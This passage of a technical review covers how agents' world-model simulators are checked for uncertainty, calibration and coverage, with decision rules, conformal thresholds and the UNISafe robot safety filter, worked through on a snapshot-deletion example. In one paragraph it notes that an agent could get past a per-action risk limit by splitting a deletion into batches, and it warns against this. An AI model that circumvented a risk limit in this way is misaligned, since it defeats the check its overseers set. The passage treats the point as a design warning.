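There are several ways to measure how much the models disagree. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stops a rollout when the largest difference between any two models passes a threshold. Without this rule, a simulated robot arm performed worse with planning than without it. *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) lists several other measures and cites earlier evidence that none of them is best in every environment. For the snapshots, the largest difference is 0.048, which is large relative to the average of 0.02.

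### Three predictors for a robot's actions

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedSkills*, used disagreement at the moment of choice. A robot's existing control policy proposes five actions. Three separately trained predictors forecast the effect of each action and score it. The program then ranks the actions by

average score − standard deviation of the three scores

If three predictors score an action at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives a final score of 0.42. If all three predictors score another action at 0.6, the standard deviation is zero and its final score is 0.6, so it ranks higher despite its lower average.

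To train the predictors, the researchers restored a saved simulator state and carried out each proposed action from it, so the training data covered actions the robot wouldn't normally have chosen. They then tested the rule on 1,800 simulated pick-and-place tasks. The program chose only the first action in each task, and the original policy chose the rest. A task counts as a "rescue" if it would have failed with the original first choice but succeeded with the new one, and as "spoiled" if the reverse happened.

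| Method of choosing | Tasks completed | Rescued | Spoiled | First action changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 33.94% | none | none | none |
| Best single predictor | 35.94% | 104 | 68 | 1,477 |
| Average of three | 35.72% | 103 | 71 | 1,506 |
| Average minus standard deviation | 36.72% | 87 | 37 | 986 |

Averaging the three predictors' scores was no better than using the best predictor alone. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average nearly halved the number of spoiled tasks, partly because the program changed the policy's first choice less often. In these tests, each predictor scored actions relative to that first choice, which always got 0. Another action could replace it only if its average score was larger than the standard deviation of its three scores. The changes the program still made were also less likely to spoil a task, with 3.8 percent doing so, compared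 with 4.7 percent under plain averaging.

The full system adds a small network that compares the predicted effects, but this raised success only to 36.83 percent. On a second benchmark with 50 kinds of task, where the system chose repeatedly during each task, success rose from 76.28 to 78.64 percent. This gain is less certain. Success at turning a dial fell by 30 points, and when Wang, Zhang and colleagues resampled the tasks, the 95 percent interval for the overall gain ran from −1.3 to +6.2 points.

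The same rule could change the storage agent's decision if the risks were lower. Suppose all three probabilities of permanent loss were a tenth as large, averaging 0.002. Deleting now would have an expected value of about 5.6, slightly better than the 4.9 for archiving first. But the three models' expected values for deleting now would have a standard deviation of 2.1. Subtracting that from 5.6 leaves 3.5, which is less than 4.9, so the agent would archive the snapshots first (assuming the models agree about archiving).

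### When all the models are wrong together

Disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models. The error b that a model makes about an action can be split into a part c that every model shares and a part d_m that belongs to model m:

b_m = c + d_m

Suppose, as in the earlier example of repeated rollouts, that b has a standard deviation of 5, and that c and d have standard deviations of 4 and 3 (4² + 3² = 5²). Averaging three models reduces the typical error from 5 to 4.4, and adding more models cannot bring it below 4. The spread between the models reflects only d, so it understates the error however many models the developers add.

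The models in an ensemble would share an error if developers trained them on resampled versions of the old deletion records. Careful administrators caused harm in only 2 of the 602 recorded deletions, so nearly every model would put the risk between 0 and 0.8 percent, far below the 10 percent that applies to the agent. Resampling can't correct this error because the records don't include what the administrators knew.

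Methods that rely on disagreement usually assume that the models' shared bias is negligible. Frauenknecht and colleagues state this assumption explicitly in their 2025 paper, for the region where they use the models. In their 2026 paper, they add that disagreement indicates error only if the models are flexible enough to represent the real process. For example, five straight lines fitted to a curve can agree closely and all be wrong.

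The three predictors in *EmbodiedSkills* share their training data and the network that processes the images, and differ mainly in their random starting values. Wang, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this can produce correlated errors and contribute to harmful choices. Language models in an ensemble may share even more. Five runs of one model with different prompts all use the same weights, and three versions fine-tuned from the same base can all lack the same fact about how a storage system works.

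### Adding models that fail differently

*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) distinguishes model uncertainty caused by limited data from model uncertainty caused by the training procedure, such as its random starting values. Restarting the training varies only the procedure. Resampling the data imitates the effect of a different sample, but Liu and colleagues found that it brought no improvement over different starting values alone. Their agent also gained little from using more than five networks. These tests measured driving reward, so they don't show whether resampling would reveal more errors about rare harms.

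Separate data can expose an error that resampling can't. For the storage agent, that data could be records from another company, or trial deletions on a copy of the system, using cases that weren't chosen for being safe. A model trained on the trial deletions would estimate a risk near 10 percent, and its disagreement with the models trained on the old records would reveal the problem.

Using a different type of model can help when the errors come from the model's form, because different types, such as a Markov chain and a language model, make different simplifications. The evidence on mixing types is weak. Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined different kinds of image-processing networks and got success rates of 36.17 to 36.61 percent, slightly below the 36.72 percent from three predictors that used the same network. The combinations also differed in other ways, and the test didn't measure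 whether mixing networks made errors less correlated.

Developers can also build models on different causal hypotheses. Suppose model 3 gives a high probability of permanent loss, 0.049, because it includes the possibility that newer backups store only the changes made since the snapshots. Deleting the snapshots would then make those backups unreadable. In models 1 and 2, every backup is complete in itself. The agent can test this by restoring the backups on a separate machine that has no access to the snapshots. If they all restore correctly, it can discard model 3, and the average probability of permanent loss falls from 0.02 to 0.0055. Deleting now would then be worth about 2.0, which is still less than archiving first. This calculation weights the remaining two models equally, although evidence may favour one of them.

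## Checking that the simulated outcomes and their probabilities are right

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error that they all share. To find such errors, developers have to compare the simulator with something outside it, such as the rules of the environment, a random process with known odds, or records of what really happened. They need to establish that:

1. each simulated future is possible;
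2. every future that matters to the decision appears;
3. the probabilities match how often the outcomes occur;
4. the accuracy lasts until the horizon;
5. a different action changes the prediction in the right way.

### Impossible futures

In a game with known rules, a program can check every simulated step. In *Beyond Visual Fidelity*, Parisot, Fernandez Pradier and colleagues (2026) built a small version of Pac-Man in which a player eats pellets on a grid while three ghosts move at random. A simulated step is valid if it obeys the rules: the player goes where the action sends it, the walls stay in place, and no ghost jumps or disappears. The step doesn't have to match a recorded game, because the ghosts could have moved differently. A rollout, or sequence of simulated steps, stays valid until a step breaks a rule.

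The researchers compared four models, two categorical and two continuous. Categorical models choose each patch of the next picture from a fixed list, while continuous models turn random noise into colours. One model of each kind generates the picture patch by patch, and the other refines the whole picture over several passes. All four predicted the player, walls and pellets almost perfectly one step ahead, so most of the differences between them came from the ghosts.

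Categorical models broke the fewest rules with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely option. About 86 percent of the patch-by-patch version's rollouts stayed valid for 64 steps, even with a fifth of the largest training budget. But a greedy model predicts the same future every time it starts from the same situation, so its rollouts can all be valid and still miss a rare loss.

### Missing futures and the number of rollouts

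*PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) measured how many of the possible outcomes a video model produces. Eleven models received a starting picture and a description of an action, such as rolling a bowling ball or flipping a bottle, and generated 50 videos of each scenario. For 25 scenarios, people could list the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The models produced between 42 and 72 percent of the listed outcomes on average. When four of the models generated twice as many videos, three of them produced more of the outcomes.

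An outcome may be missing because the model never generates it, or because it is rare and the sample is too small. If an outcome has probability p in each rollout, the chance of seeing it at least once in n rollouts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Probability of the outcome | Seen at least once in 10 rollouts | Seen at least once in 50 rollouts | Rollouts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 65% | 99% | 29 |
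| 0.02 | 18% | 64% | 149 |
| 0.001 | 1% | 5% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper limit when an outcome never appears. Suppose the storage agent runs 50 rollouts of the deletion and sees no permanent loss. Setting (1 − p)⁵⁰ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.058, so the agent can be 95 percent confident that the simulator's probability of a loss is below 5.8 percent. This limit is too high to settle the decision, because deleting now is better than archiving first only if the probability is below about 0.27 percent. The agent would need about 1,120 rollouts without a loss to lower the limit that far.

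Showing with 95 percent confidence that the simulator's loss rate is below the owner's limit of one in a thousand takes 2,995 rollouts without a loss. If the simulator's loss rate were half the limit, that many rollouts would all avoid a loss only 22 percent of the time.

These limits apply only to the simulator. Fifty deletions on the real storage system without a loss would put an upper limit of 5.8 percent on the real risk, provided the agent's deletions are of the same kind as those fifty.

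### Comparing probabilities with known odds

Total variation distance, which Jang and colleagues also used, is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

If a model produces one outcome 70 percent of the time and another 30 percent, but the correct split is 50/50, the total variation distance is ½(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.20. This is the share of the probability that would have to move from the first outcome to the second to correct the forecast.

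For the snapshots, a simulator that gave probabilities of 0.92, 0.08 and 0 instead of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 would have a distance of only 0.02. But an agent that relied on it would delete the snapshots now. A simulator with a small distance can therefore still make an error that changes the decision, if the outcome it misses is harmful enough.

Measuring the distance requires knowing the correct probabilities. In *CaliBench*, Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) therefore used nine scenes with known odds, including a die, a 20-ball lottery, a roulette wheel and a ball rolling towards a fork. They gave six video models the same picture and instructions 32 times, changing only the random seed. A language model read the outcome of each video, and it agreed with human readings for 152 of 162 videos. Some videos had no readable outcome, for instance because extra balls appeared. The table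 excludes these videos and gives the distances for three of the scenes.

| Model | Ball at a fork (2 outcomes) | Die (6 outcomes) | Lottery (20 outcomes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAN-2.7 | 0.25 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SeeDance-2.0 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| HappyHorse-1.0 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Runway Gen-4.5 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Cosmos3-Super | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Perfect simulator, average over 32 readable videos | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
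| Same outcome every time | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.95 |

A model that always returns the same one of k equally likely outcomes has a distance of 1 − 1/k. Veo 3.1 did this with the die, which landed on the same face in all 32 videos. HappyHorse-1.0 drew the same lottery ball in every readable video, although in the fork test it sent the ball down each branch equally often. Good calibration on one random process is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on another. Detecting this kind of mode collapse takes more than one video, because any single throw of the die can look natural.

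Even a perfect simulator has a distance above zero in a small sample, and the distance grows with the number of outcomes. Cosmos3-Super's seemingly poor lottery result is based on only 7 readable videos, and seven draws from a fair lottery would also have an average distance of 0.70.

To separate errors from sampling noise, Sadeghi and colleagues used a chi-squared test, which adds up the following over all outcomes:

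χ² = Σ (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

They then drew 50,000 samples from the correct distribution and counted how often chance alone gave a value at least as large. Of the 54 combinations of model and scene, 44 had enough readable videos for the test. After a correction for the number of tests, 28 of these showed significant miscalibration. The other 16 may still be miscalibrated, because 32 videos are only enough to detect large errors reliably. On the roulette wheel, for example, green has a probability of 1/37, so even a perfect simulator would produce no green in 42 percent of 32-video samples.

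Part of the concentration may come from how developers run the models. On the one model where they could change it, Sadeghi and colleagues varied guidance, a setting that makes a generator follow its prompt more closely. Weaker guidance gave more varied outcomes but fewer readable videos.

Pu and colleagues found similar errors in their other 25 scenarios, which have known probabilities. Across the eleven models, the average distance from the correct distributions was 0.312, compared with 0.083 for equally large samples drawn from the correct distributions themselves. Generating 100 videos per scenario instead of 50 barely changed the distance. More rollouts can reveal an outcome that a smaller sample missed, but they don't correct the probability the model gives it.

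The language model that labeled the videos agreed with a human panel on 81 percent of the videos for which both gave a clear answer. Random labeling errors would mostly spread the counts over more outcomes and hide a collapse, but a consistent bias toward one answer would exaggerate it.

Language models did no better when they described the outcome in words. Pu and colleagues gave five of them, including GPT-5.5, the same pictures and actions, and collected 50 predictions for each scenario. Their average distances ranged from 0.35 to 0.42. These tests sampled one outcome per call, but Jang and colleagues had found that a model is usually more accurate when it describes the whole distribution at once. The result is therefore stronger evidence against repeated sampling than against language models in general.

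Developers could also set known odds for the storage agent. They could prepare 1,000 test cases that look the same to the agent. Of these, 900 would contain unneeded snapshots, 80 would contain needed snapshots with another copy, and 20 would contain the only copy of some needed records. A calibrated simulator given only the agent's information, and trained on cases with the same mix, should return probabilities close to 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02.

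### Valid futures with the wrong probabilities

The Pac-Man experiment shows that validity is a poor indicator of calibration. Parisot and colleagues compared the distribution of simulated ghost positions after one step with the exact probabilities under the rules of the game. In the table, each model samples its predictions instead of always taking the most likely one.

| Model | Share of rollouts still valid, averaged over 64 steps | Total variation distance after one step |
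|---|---|---|
| Categorical, patch by patch | 73.9% | 0.30 |
| Categorical, whole picture | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Continuous, patch by patch | 47.4% | 0.33 |
| Continuous, whole picture | 18.6% | 0.34 |

The model with the most valid rollouts had by far the worst probabilities, while the one with the fewest was almost as well calibrated as the best. The two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the models were trained slightly longer for the validity figures, and the continuous models used fewer steps to turn noise into a picture. Some of the distance is also sampling error, since Parisot and colleagues drew only 32 samples per situation and three ghosts can move in many combinations. But sampling error can't explain the gap between 0.67 and the other three values.

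Some world models predict a spread around an average instead of a list of outcomes, and developers can compare that spread with the real one. In *STORI*, Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025) changed the Atari game BankHeist so that the player had a 0.1 percent chance at each step of jumping to another city. They tested two world models, DreamerV3 and STORM, by repeating one action for 1,000 steps with and without the jumps. The jumps raised the game's variance by 299 in the DreamerV3 test and 324 in the STORM test, but the variance the models predicted rose by only 0.005 and 0.012, respectively.

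The models clearly failed to follow the change, but the size of the error is uncertain. The paper concludes that they underestimate variance 300-fold, although 300 is the difference between two variances, not their ratio. A run of 1,000 steps also contains only one jump on average, so the measured variance could depend heavily on when a single jump happened.

### Scoring forecasts of events that happen once

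A real deletion happens only once, so developers can't check its simulated probabilities by repeating it. They can instead group forecasts from many different deletions. If the simulator is calibrated, about 10 percent of the deletions forecast to have a 10 percent risk of harm should cause harm.

A simulator can be calibrated and still be no help in distinguishing dangerous actions from safe ones. For example, if 2 percent of all deletions cause a permanent loss, a simulator that assigns every deletion a 2 percent chance of permanent loss is calibrated.

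A proper scoring rule rewards both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart. It gives each forecast a score once the outcome is known, and a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the true probability. One such rule is the logarithmic score, for which lower is better:

score = −ln(probability that the forecast gave to what happened)

If the true probability of a loss is q and the forecast is p, the average score is

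−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

Suppose a harmful outcome has true probability q and the simulation assigns it probability p. The expected log loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), where lower is better. Its derivative with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which equals zero only when p = q. Overstating or understating the risk therefore makes the average score worse.

The next table shows this score for the three models of the snapshot deletion and for their average, assuming 100 comparable deletions that all have the same forecast.

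| Forecast of permanent loss | Total score if 2 losses occur | Total score if no losses occur |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1: 0.001 | 13.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2: 0.010 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| Model 3: 0.049 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Average: 0.020 | 9.8 | 2.0 |

With two losses, the average forecast scores best and model 1 scores worst, because it gave each loss a probability of only one in a thousand. A simulator that gave a loss zero probability would get an infinitely bad score. But if the true risk is 2 percent, 100 deletions have a 13 percent chance of including no losses, and model 1 would then score best, so a good score on a short record is weak evidence that a simulator handles rare harms well.

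The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for a loss, 0 otherwise), is also proper, but it can rank models differently. With two losses in 100 deletions, it gives model 1 a total of 2.00 and model 3 a total of 2.04, which reverses their ranking under the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the better choice for rare and serious harms because it penalises a forecast of nearly zero much more heavily when the harm occurs.

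No scoring rule can make up for unsuitable records. For example, scoring forecasts against the careful administrators' deletions would favour forecasts that greatly understate the risk the agent faces. Trial deletions on a copy of the system would give a fairer test.

### Accuracy over the whole horizon

A simulator can predict the next step well and still go wrong later. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to simulate text environments. Their Qwen2.5-7B model predicted the exact next state 99.9 percent of the time in household tasks and 79.1 percent in an online shop.

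They then had seven agents attempt tasks inside the simulator and replayed the same actions in the real environment. They measured consistency by dividing the replay's success rate by the agent's success rate when it acted directly in the real environment. The ratio averaged 0.96 for the household tasks and 0.67 for the shop.

If every wrong prediction ruined a rollout, a one-step accuracy of 79 percent would leave about 9 percent of ten-step rollouts usable (0.79¹⁰). The ratio of 0.67 suggests that many of the errors didn't affect the task. But the ratio can miss errors because it compares overall success rates, not individual states. For some agents it was above 1. It also doesn't test whether the predicted probabilities are right.

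The shop was harder to simulate because the model had to invent search results. Starting the rollouts from real results raised the ratio for GPT-4o from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent can also start its simulations from real data wherever reading that data is harmless. The storage agent, for instance, can list the real backups before it simulates a restore.

A simulator can also become less reliable when the agent changes. The training data for these simulators came from GPT-4o, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had a ratio of only 0.16 in the shop. In a separate test on science tasks, training on the actions of four agents instead of one raised GPT-4o-mini's ratio from 0.49 to 0.81, even though GPT-4o-mini was not one of the four.

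Robot simulators drift too. WorldOracle, a benchmark by a team from several universities and companies, gives world models a real starting state and a real sequence of robot actions. *World models hallucinate successful robot grasps* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 54.0 for visual accuracy over the first 30 seconds but 26.6 over complete tasks. GE-Sim 2.0's score fell only from 73.9 to 63.3, so drift varies a lot between models. The post summarises a trade-press report and doesn't explain how the benchmark calculates these scores.

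Small errors in the probabilities can also add up over a rollout, but none of these tests measures whether the probabilities stay accurate late in one. Parisot and colleagues measured calibration one step ahead, and the videos in *CaliBench* last only three to five seconds.

In the three-state model of the snapshot deletion, an open case had a 1 percent chance of a loss each week and a 50 percent chance of staying open, which gave a total risk of 0.02. A simulator that gets the weekly risk of loss right but gives cases a 90 percent chance of staying open would give a total risk of 0.01 / (1 − 0.90) = 0.10, five times too high. A test of first-week losses would miss this error. Developers therefore need to compare forecasts with outcomes at the horizon and at earlier dates that matter, such as when the month-end jobs run.

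A test result can also go out of date. In another BankHeist test, Barsainyan and colleagues started hiding parts of the map partway through the game. DreamerV3's prediction error rose about sevenfold and STORM's about fivefold. If the company changes its backup system, old test results for the storage simulator may no longer apply.

### Responding to the action

A simulated outcome can be possible but still wrong for the action the agent took. In one WorldOracle case, a real robot arm reached for a piece of fruit and missed. Given the same movements, a world model produced a video in which the gripper lifted the fruit. O’Shei reports that seven leading models routinely made this kind of mistake. On one set of robot recordings, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for the arm's position but only 45.4 for the object the arm was handling.

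This probably happens because demonstration recordings mostly show successful grasps, so a model learns that an object moves with a closing gripper whether or not they touch. Similarly, a storage simulator trained on logs in which nearly every restore succeeded could predict a successful restore even when no other copy exists, and so classify a permanent loss as recoverable.

Testing this requires pairs of situations that differ either in a relevant fact, which should change the probabilities, or only in an irrelevant detail, which should not. Pu and colleagues tested both kinds of pair. When they tilted a pencil that was about to fall, the predicted directions often changed too little or in the wrong way. When they added a sign to a board on which a ball drops through pegs, several models changed their predictions although the sign couldn't affect the ball.

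They also tried to correct the pencil predictions by retraining the video model Wan2.2 on different mixtures of pencils falling left and right. An upright pencil should fall left half the time, and one that leans left should always fall left. The table gives the share of readable videos in which the pencil fell left.

| Share of training videos with a fall to the left | Upright pencil (correct: 50%) | Pencil leaning left (correct: 100%) |
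|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 3% |
| 20% | 32% | 50% |
| 50% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 98% | 100% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

No mixture of training videos produced the right result for both pencils. More videos of falls to the left made both pencils fall left more often, whichever way they started. Similarly, adding more losses to a storage simulator's training data might only make it rate every deletion as riskier. To make the risk depend on whether another copy exists, the data would need to include cases with and without one, and the simulator would need some evidence of whether a copy exists in each case.

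### Searching for bad futures

In most rollouts from ordinary sampling, nothing goes wrong. Developers can search for bad futures deliberately by asking a language model to explain how a deletion might destroy records, or by making the hidden facts that lead to a loss more common in the simulation. This can reveal a danger that nobody had listed. But the share of bad futures found this way depends on how the developers searched, so it isn't an estimate of the risk.

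To recover the simulator's own probability, each rollout needs a weight. Let p(τ) be the ordinary probability of a trajectory τ and r(τ) its probability during the search. The weight is

w(τ) = p(τ) / r(τ)

The simulator adds up the weights of the rollouts that end in a loss and divides by the total number of rollouts. On average, each trajectory contributes r(τ) × p(τ) / r(τ) = p(τ), so the result is the ordinary probability of a loss. This works only if the search gives every trajectory that ends in a loss a nonzero probability.

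Suppose the storage simulator normally gives a 10 percent chance that somebody needs the snapshots and, in those cases, a 20 percent chance that no other copy exists. For the search, the developers raise both to 50 percent. A loss now occurs in about 25 of 100 rollouts instead of 2. Each of these rollouts gets the weight

(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.08

and the estimated probability is 25 × 0.08 / 100 = 0.02. The standard deviation of this estimate is about 0.0035, compared with 0.014 for 100 ordinary rollouts. Ordinary sampling would need about 1,600 rollouts to be as precise. Without the weights, the agent would put the risk at 25 percent and refuse deletions that are reasonable.

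The calculation is easy here because the developers changed only two known probabilities. If they instead ask a language model to describe a disaster, the weight depends on the probability of every word it writes, and a few rollouts can make up most of the total. Treating the description as a new outcome to investigate is then more practical. The developers first check that it could happen in the real system, since a search also finds outcomes caused by the simulator's mistakes. They then estimate its probability from the facts it depends on, such as how often newer backups need the old snapshots.

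An action may be unsafe even if a search of its simulated outcomes finds no harm, because a model can fail to generate an outcome even when prompted for it. When Pu and colleagues named the desired outcome in the prompt, four video models produced it only 38 to 58 percent of the time.

They also tested a way to get more varied futures without weighting the rollouts. It chooses the random noise for a group of rollouts so that their starting points are further apart, but each starting point still follows the usual distribution on its own. The share of rollouts that end in a loss is therefore still an unbiased estimate of the simulator's probability of a loss. With Cosmos 3 Super, 50 videos covered 64 percent of the possible outcomes, up from 55 percent without this method.

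## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse

After a simulator returns several possible futures with their probabilities, the agent still needs a rule for choosing an action. Two reasonable rules can lead to different actions from the same forecast. Four rules are in common use, and their results differ most for actions like C, which has a 99.5 percent chance of +10 and a 0.5 percent chance of destroying the only copy of the records.

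### Four rules for one forecast

The expected-value rule picks the action with the highest average value:

E[V | a] = Σ p(outcome | a) × V(outcome)

It suits frequent decisions whose losses the owner can absorb, but not a loss that nobody can make good.

A probability limit names a harm and forbids any action that makes it too likely:

p(harm | a) ≤ δ

If the harm is irreversible loss and δ is 1 percent, deleting now (A) exceeds the limit because its risk is 2 percent. This rule suits harms that no gain should outweigh, and it doesn't require giving them a numerical value. But it treats losing one record the same as losing the whole archive. An agent can also get around it by splitting the work. If it deletes the snapshots in ten batches, each with an independent risk of 0.2 percent, every batch passes, although the total risk is still about 2 percent. The limit therefore has to cover the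 whole task.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average loss over the worst share of cases. For A, the worst 5 percent consists of the 2 percent in which records disappear and 3 of the 8 percentage points in which staff restore a job:

(0.02 × 1,000 + 0.03 × 20) / 0.05 = 412

For archiving first (B), every case in the worst 5 percent is a loss of 5, so the average is 5. The general formula, for a loss L and a share α, is

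CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(L − c, 0)] / α }

where the best c is the loss at which the worst share begins. For A this is 20, and 20 + (0.02 × 980) / 0.05 again gives 412.

CVaR reflects how severe the bad cases are, so it suits decisions in which the size of a loss matters as much as its probability. However, the result depends on the share. For A, CVaR is 1,000 at a share of 2 percent and 12.6 at 100 percent, which is the expected value with its sign reversed. CVaR is also hard to estimate from samples. Fifty rollouts of A will typically include zero, one or two permanent losses, which give estimates of about 20, 412 or 804.

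The worst-case rule compares models instead of outcomes. It gives each action the lowest expected value that any plausible model m assigns to it, then picks the action for which this is highest:

max over a of ( min over m of E_m[V | a] )

Scoring each action by its worst result across the models suits an irreversible choice when nobody has good grounds for trusting one model more than another. But a single bad model can determine the choice. If the three models' risks for A were a tenth as large, deleting would be worth 5.6 on average but only 2.7 under model 3, so the agent would archive even if model 3 were badly wrong. Adding models can lower an action's score but never raise it. The rule also doesn't protect against an error that all the models share.

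The next table applies the rules to all three actions. It assumes that the models agree about B and disagree about C in the same proportions as about A.

| Measure | A: delete now | B: archive first | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | −12.6 | 4.9 | 4.95 |
| Probability of irreversible loss | 2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Average loss in the worst 5% of cases | 412 | 5 | 91 |
| Lowest expected value under the three models | −41.9 | 4.9 | −2.4 |

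A fails every rule. C passes a 1 percent limit but does much worse than B on the last two measures. A sensible way to combine the rules is to discard the actions that exceed a limit on irreversible harm, then take the remaining action with the highest expected value. Under the owner's stricter limit of one in a thousand, that leaves B. These rules all take the probabilities as given, and bounding the risk when the true model is unknown needs further theory.

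### When a check is worth its cost

The agent can also find out more before it chooses. Suppose a search of the access logs and job scripts costs 2 and reveals whether anything depends on the snapshots. With probability 0.90 nothing does, and the agent deletes them for +10. Otherwise it archives them, which is worth −5. The expected value is

0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−5) − 2 = 6.5

compared with 4.9 for archiving without a check. Before its cost, the check raises the expected value to 8.5, so the information is worth 8.5 − 4.9 = 3.6. The agent should pay no more than that.

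Real checks miss things. If the search finds a dependency only with probability s, the agent will sometimes delete snapshots that somebody needs, at an average value of 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × (−1,000) = −216. The plan is then worth

0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × [s × (−5) + (1 − s) × (−216)] − 2 = 21.1s − 14.6

This is more than 4.9 only if the search finds at least 92 percent of dependencies. To keep the risk of permanent loss below one in a thousand, the search must find 95 percent, assuming it misses dependencies equally often whether or not another copy exists.

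Information has value only if it can change the choice. Restoring the backups on a separate machine could rule out model 3, but even then deleting would be worth less than archiving. If the test confirmed model 3, deleting would look even worse. The agent would archive either way, so the test is not worth paying for in this decision, however much model uncertainty it removes.

The agent should respond differently to the two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the 10 percent chance of a dependency came from something that hasn't happened yet, such as a customer dispute next month that would require the old records. Checking logs today can't resolve this outcome randomness, so the agent should choose a safer or reversible action. Archiving, for example, keeps the records available if the dispute happens. If the dependency already exists and the agent doesn't know about it, the agent should look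 for it or ask someone who knows.

Splitting the variance between and within models can't reliably tell these cases apart. A more practical test is whether some record or person already has the answer, and whether getting it costs less than it is worth. The agent can then proceed as follows:

1. Set aside every action that breaks a limit on irreversible harm.
2. If a harmless check could change the choice and is worth its cost, run it and simulate again.
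3. If only a person can supply the missing fact or judge how bad a loss would be, ask.
4. Otherwise, take the remaining action with the highest expected value, counting "do nothing" as an action.
5. If every action breaks a limit, refuse and report which outcome was the reason.

### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

A limit of 1 percent makes sense only for a probability. Many safety checks produce a score without a natural scale, such as the disagreement between several networks, and someone has to decide how high is too high. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from past runs. For the storage agent it could work like this:

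1. Collect runs that went normally and that nobody used to train the model, say 99 of them.
2. Give each run one score, such as its highest disagreement at any step.
3. Choose an acceptable rate of false alarms α, say 5 percent.
4. Sort the N scores from low to high and take number k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. Here k is 95.
5. Raise an alarm whenever a new run's score exceeds the threshold.

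If the new run is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the combined ranking (ignoring ties). The score is at or below the threshold if it ranks among the lowest k, which has probability k/(N + 1), or 95 percent here.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means that any ordering of the old and new runs is equally likely. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model. But exchangeability fails when the agent, its tasks or the storage software change. It also fails for single steps, because each step depends on the ones before it, so the procedure scores whole runs.

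The conformal guarantee also covers only false alarms. An infinitely high threshold would satisfy it without ever stopping an action, so a guardrail with a valid conformal threshold can still miss most of the harm. Guaranteeing a low false-alarm rate also takes a lot of data. For a rate of one in a thousand, developers would need at least 999 normal runs.

### A robot that avoids what its model doesn't know

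Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, applied this method to robots. Their filter, UNISafe, checks each action that a robot's ordinary controller proposes. It uses a world model that compresses camera images into a latent state z, and a classifier whose margin m(z) is negative when the state is a failure, such as a toppled tower. From these it learns a safety value:

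W(z) = min{ m(z), max over a of W(z′) }

where z′ is the state that follows action a. A negative value means that the robot will fail even if it does its best from now on. The filter can therefore step in while a failure is still avoidable.

A world model may wrongly predict a safe outcome for an action it has never encountered. UNISafe therefore adds several networks that each predict the next latent state as a distribution. It measures their disagreement as

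u = entropy of the combined prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

The subtraction removes the randomness that each network already expects, which leaves model uncertainty. If u exceeds a threshold ε, the filter treats the resulting state as a failure. At every step it then applies this rule:

- If the safety value after the proposed action is above a small margin, allow the action.
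- If not, replace it with a backup action, provided that the networks agree well enough about the backup.
- If they disagree about the backup too, halt and ask a person for help.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε by conformal prediction. For a robot playing Jenga, they had 30 calibration runs and wanted 90 percent of new runs to stay within the threshold, so they set it at the 28th lowest score. Scoring each run by its highest disagreement made the threshold too high because the measure is noisy, so they let a tenth of the steps in each run exceed it. With only 30 calibration runs, the share of new runs that stay within the threshold typically varies by about 5 percentage points, depending on which runs they collected.

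The filter's accuracy depends heavily on its threshold. In a test with a simulated car and a danger zone that never appeared in training, the filter with the calibrated threshold correctly classified 95 percent of unsafe states and 93 percent of safe ones. When the researchers raised the threshold by 0.3, it caught only 43 percent of the unsafe states. When they lowered it by 0.3, it wrongly rejected 15 percent of the safe ones.

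In another simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The researchers ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe (model uncertainty) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Both kinds of uncertainty mixed | 54% | 18% | 28% |
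| Outcome randomness | 64% | 25% | 11% |

The filter that mixed both kinds of uncertainty had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but it left more than three times as many tasks unfinished. The mixed filter intervened in situations that were merely unpredictable, where more caution brought little benefit. This supports treating the two kinds separately. However, Seo and colleagues acknowledge that UNISafe ignores outcome randomness and so doesn't prepare for the worst outcomes its model predicts.

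Researchers replayed 50 recorded action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower on a real robot. With UNISafe, 8 percent still ended in failure, compared with 82 percent for the filter that covered only known failures. Because every sequence had already toppled the tower, the test measures how well a filter prevents accidents, but not how often it would interrupt a good move.

### When the networks agree and are wrong

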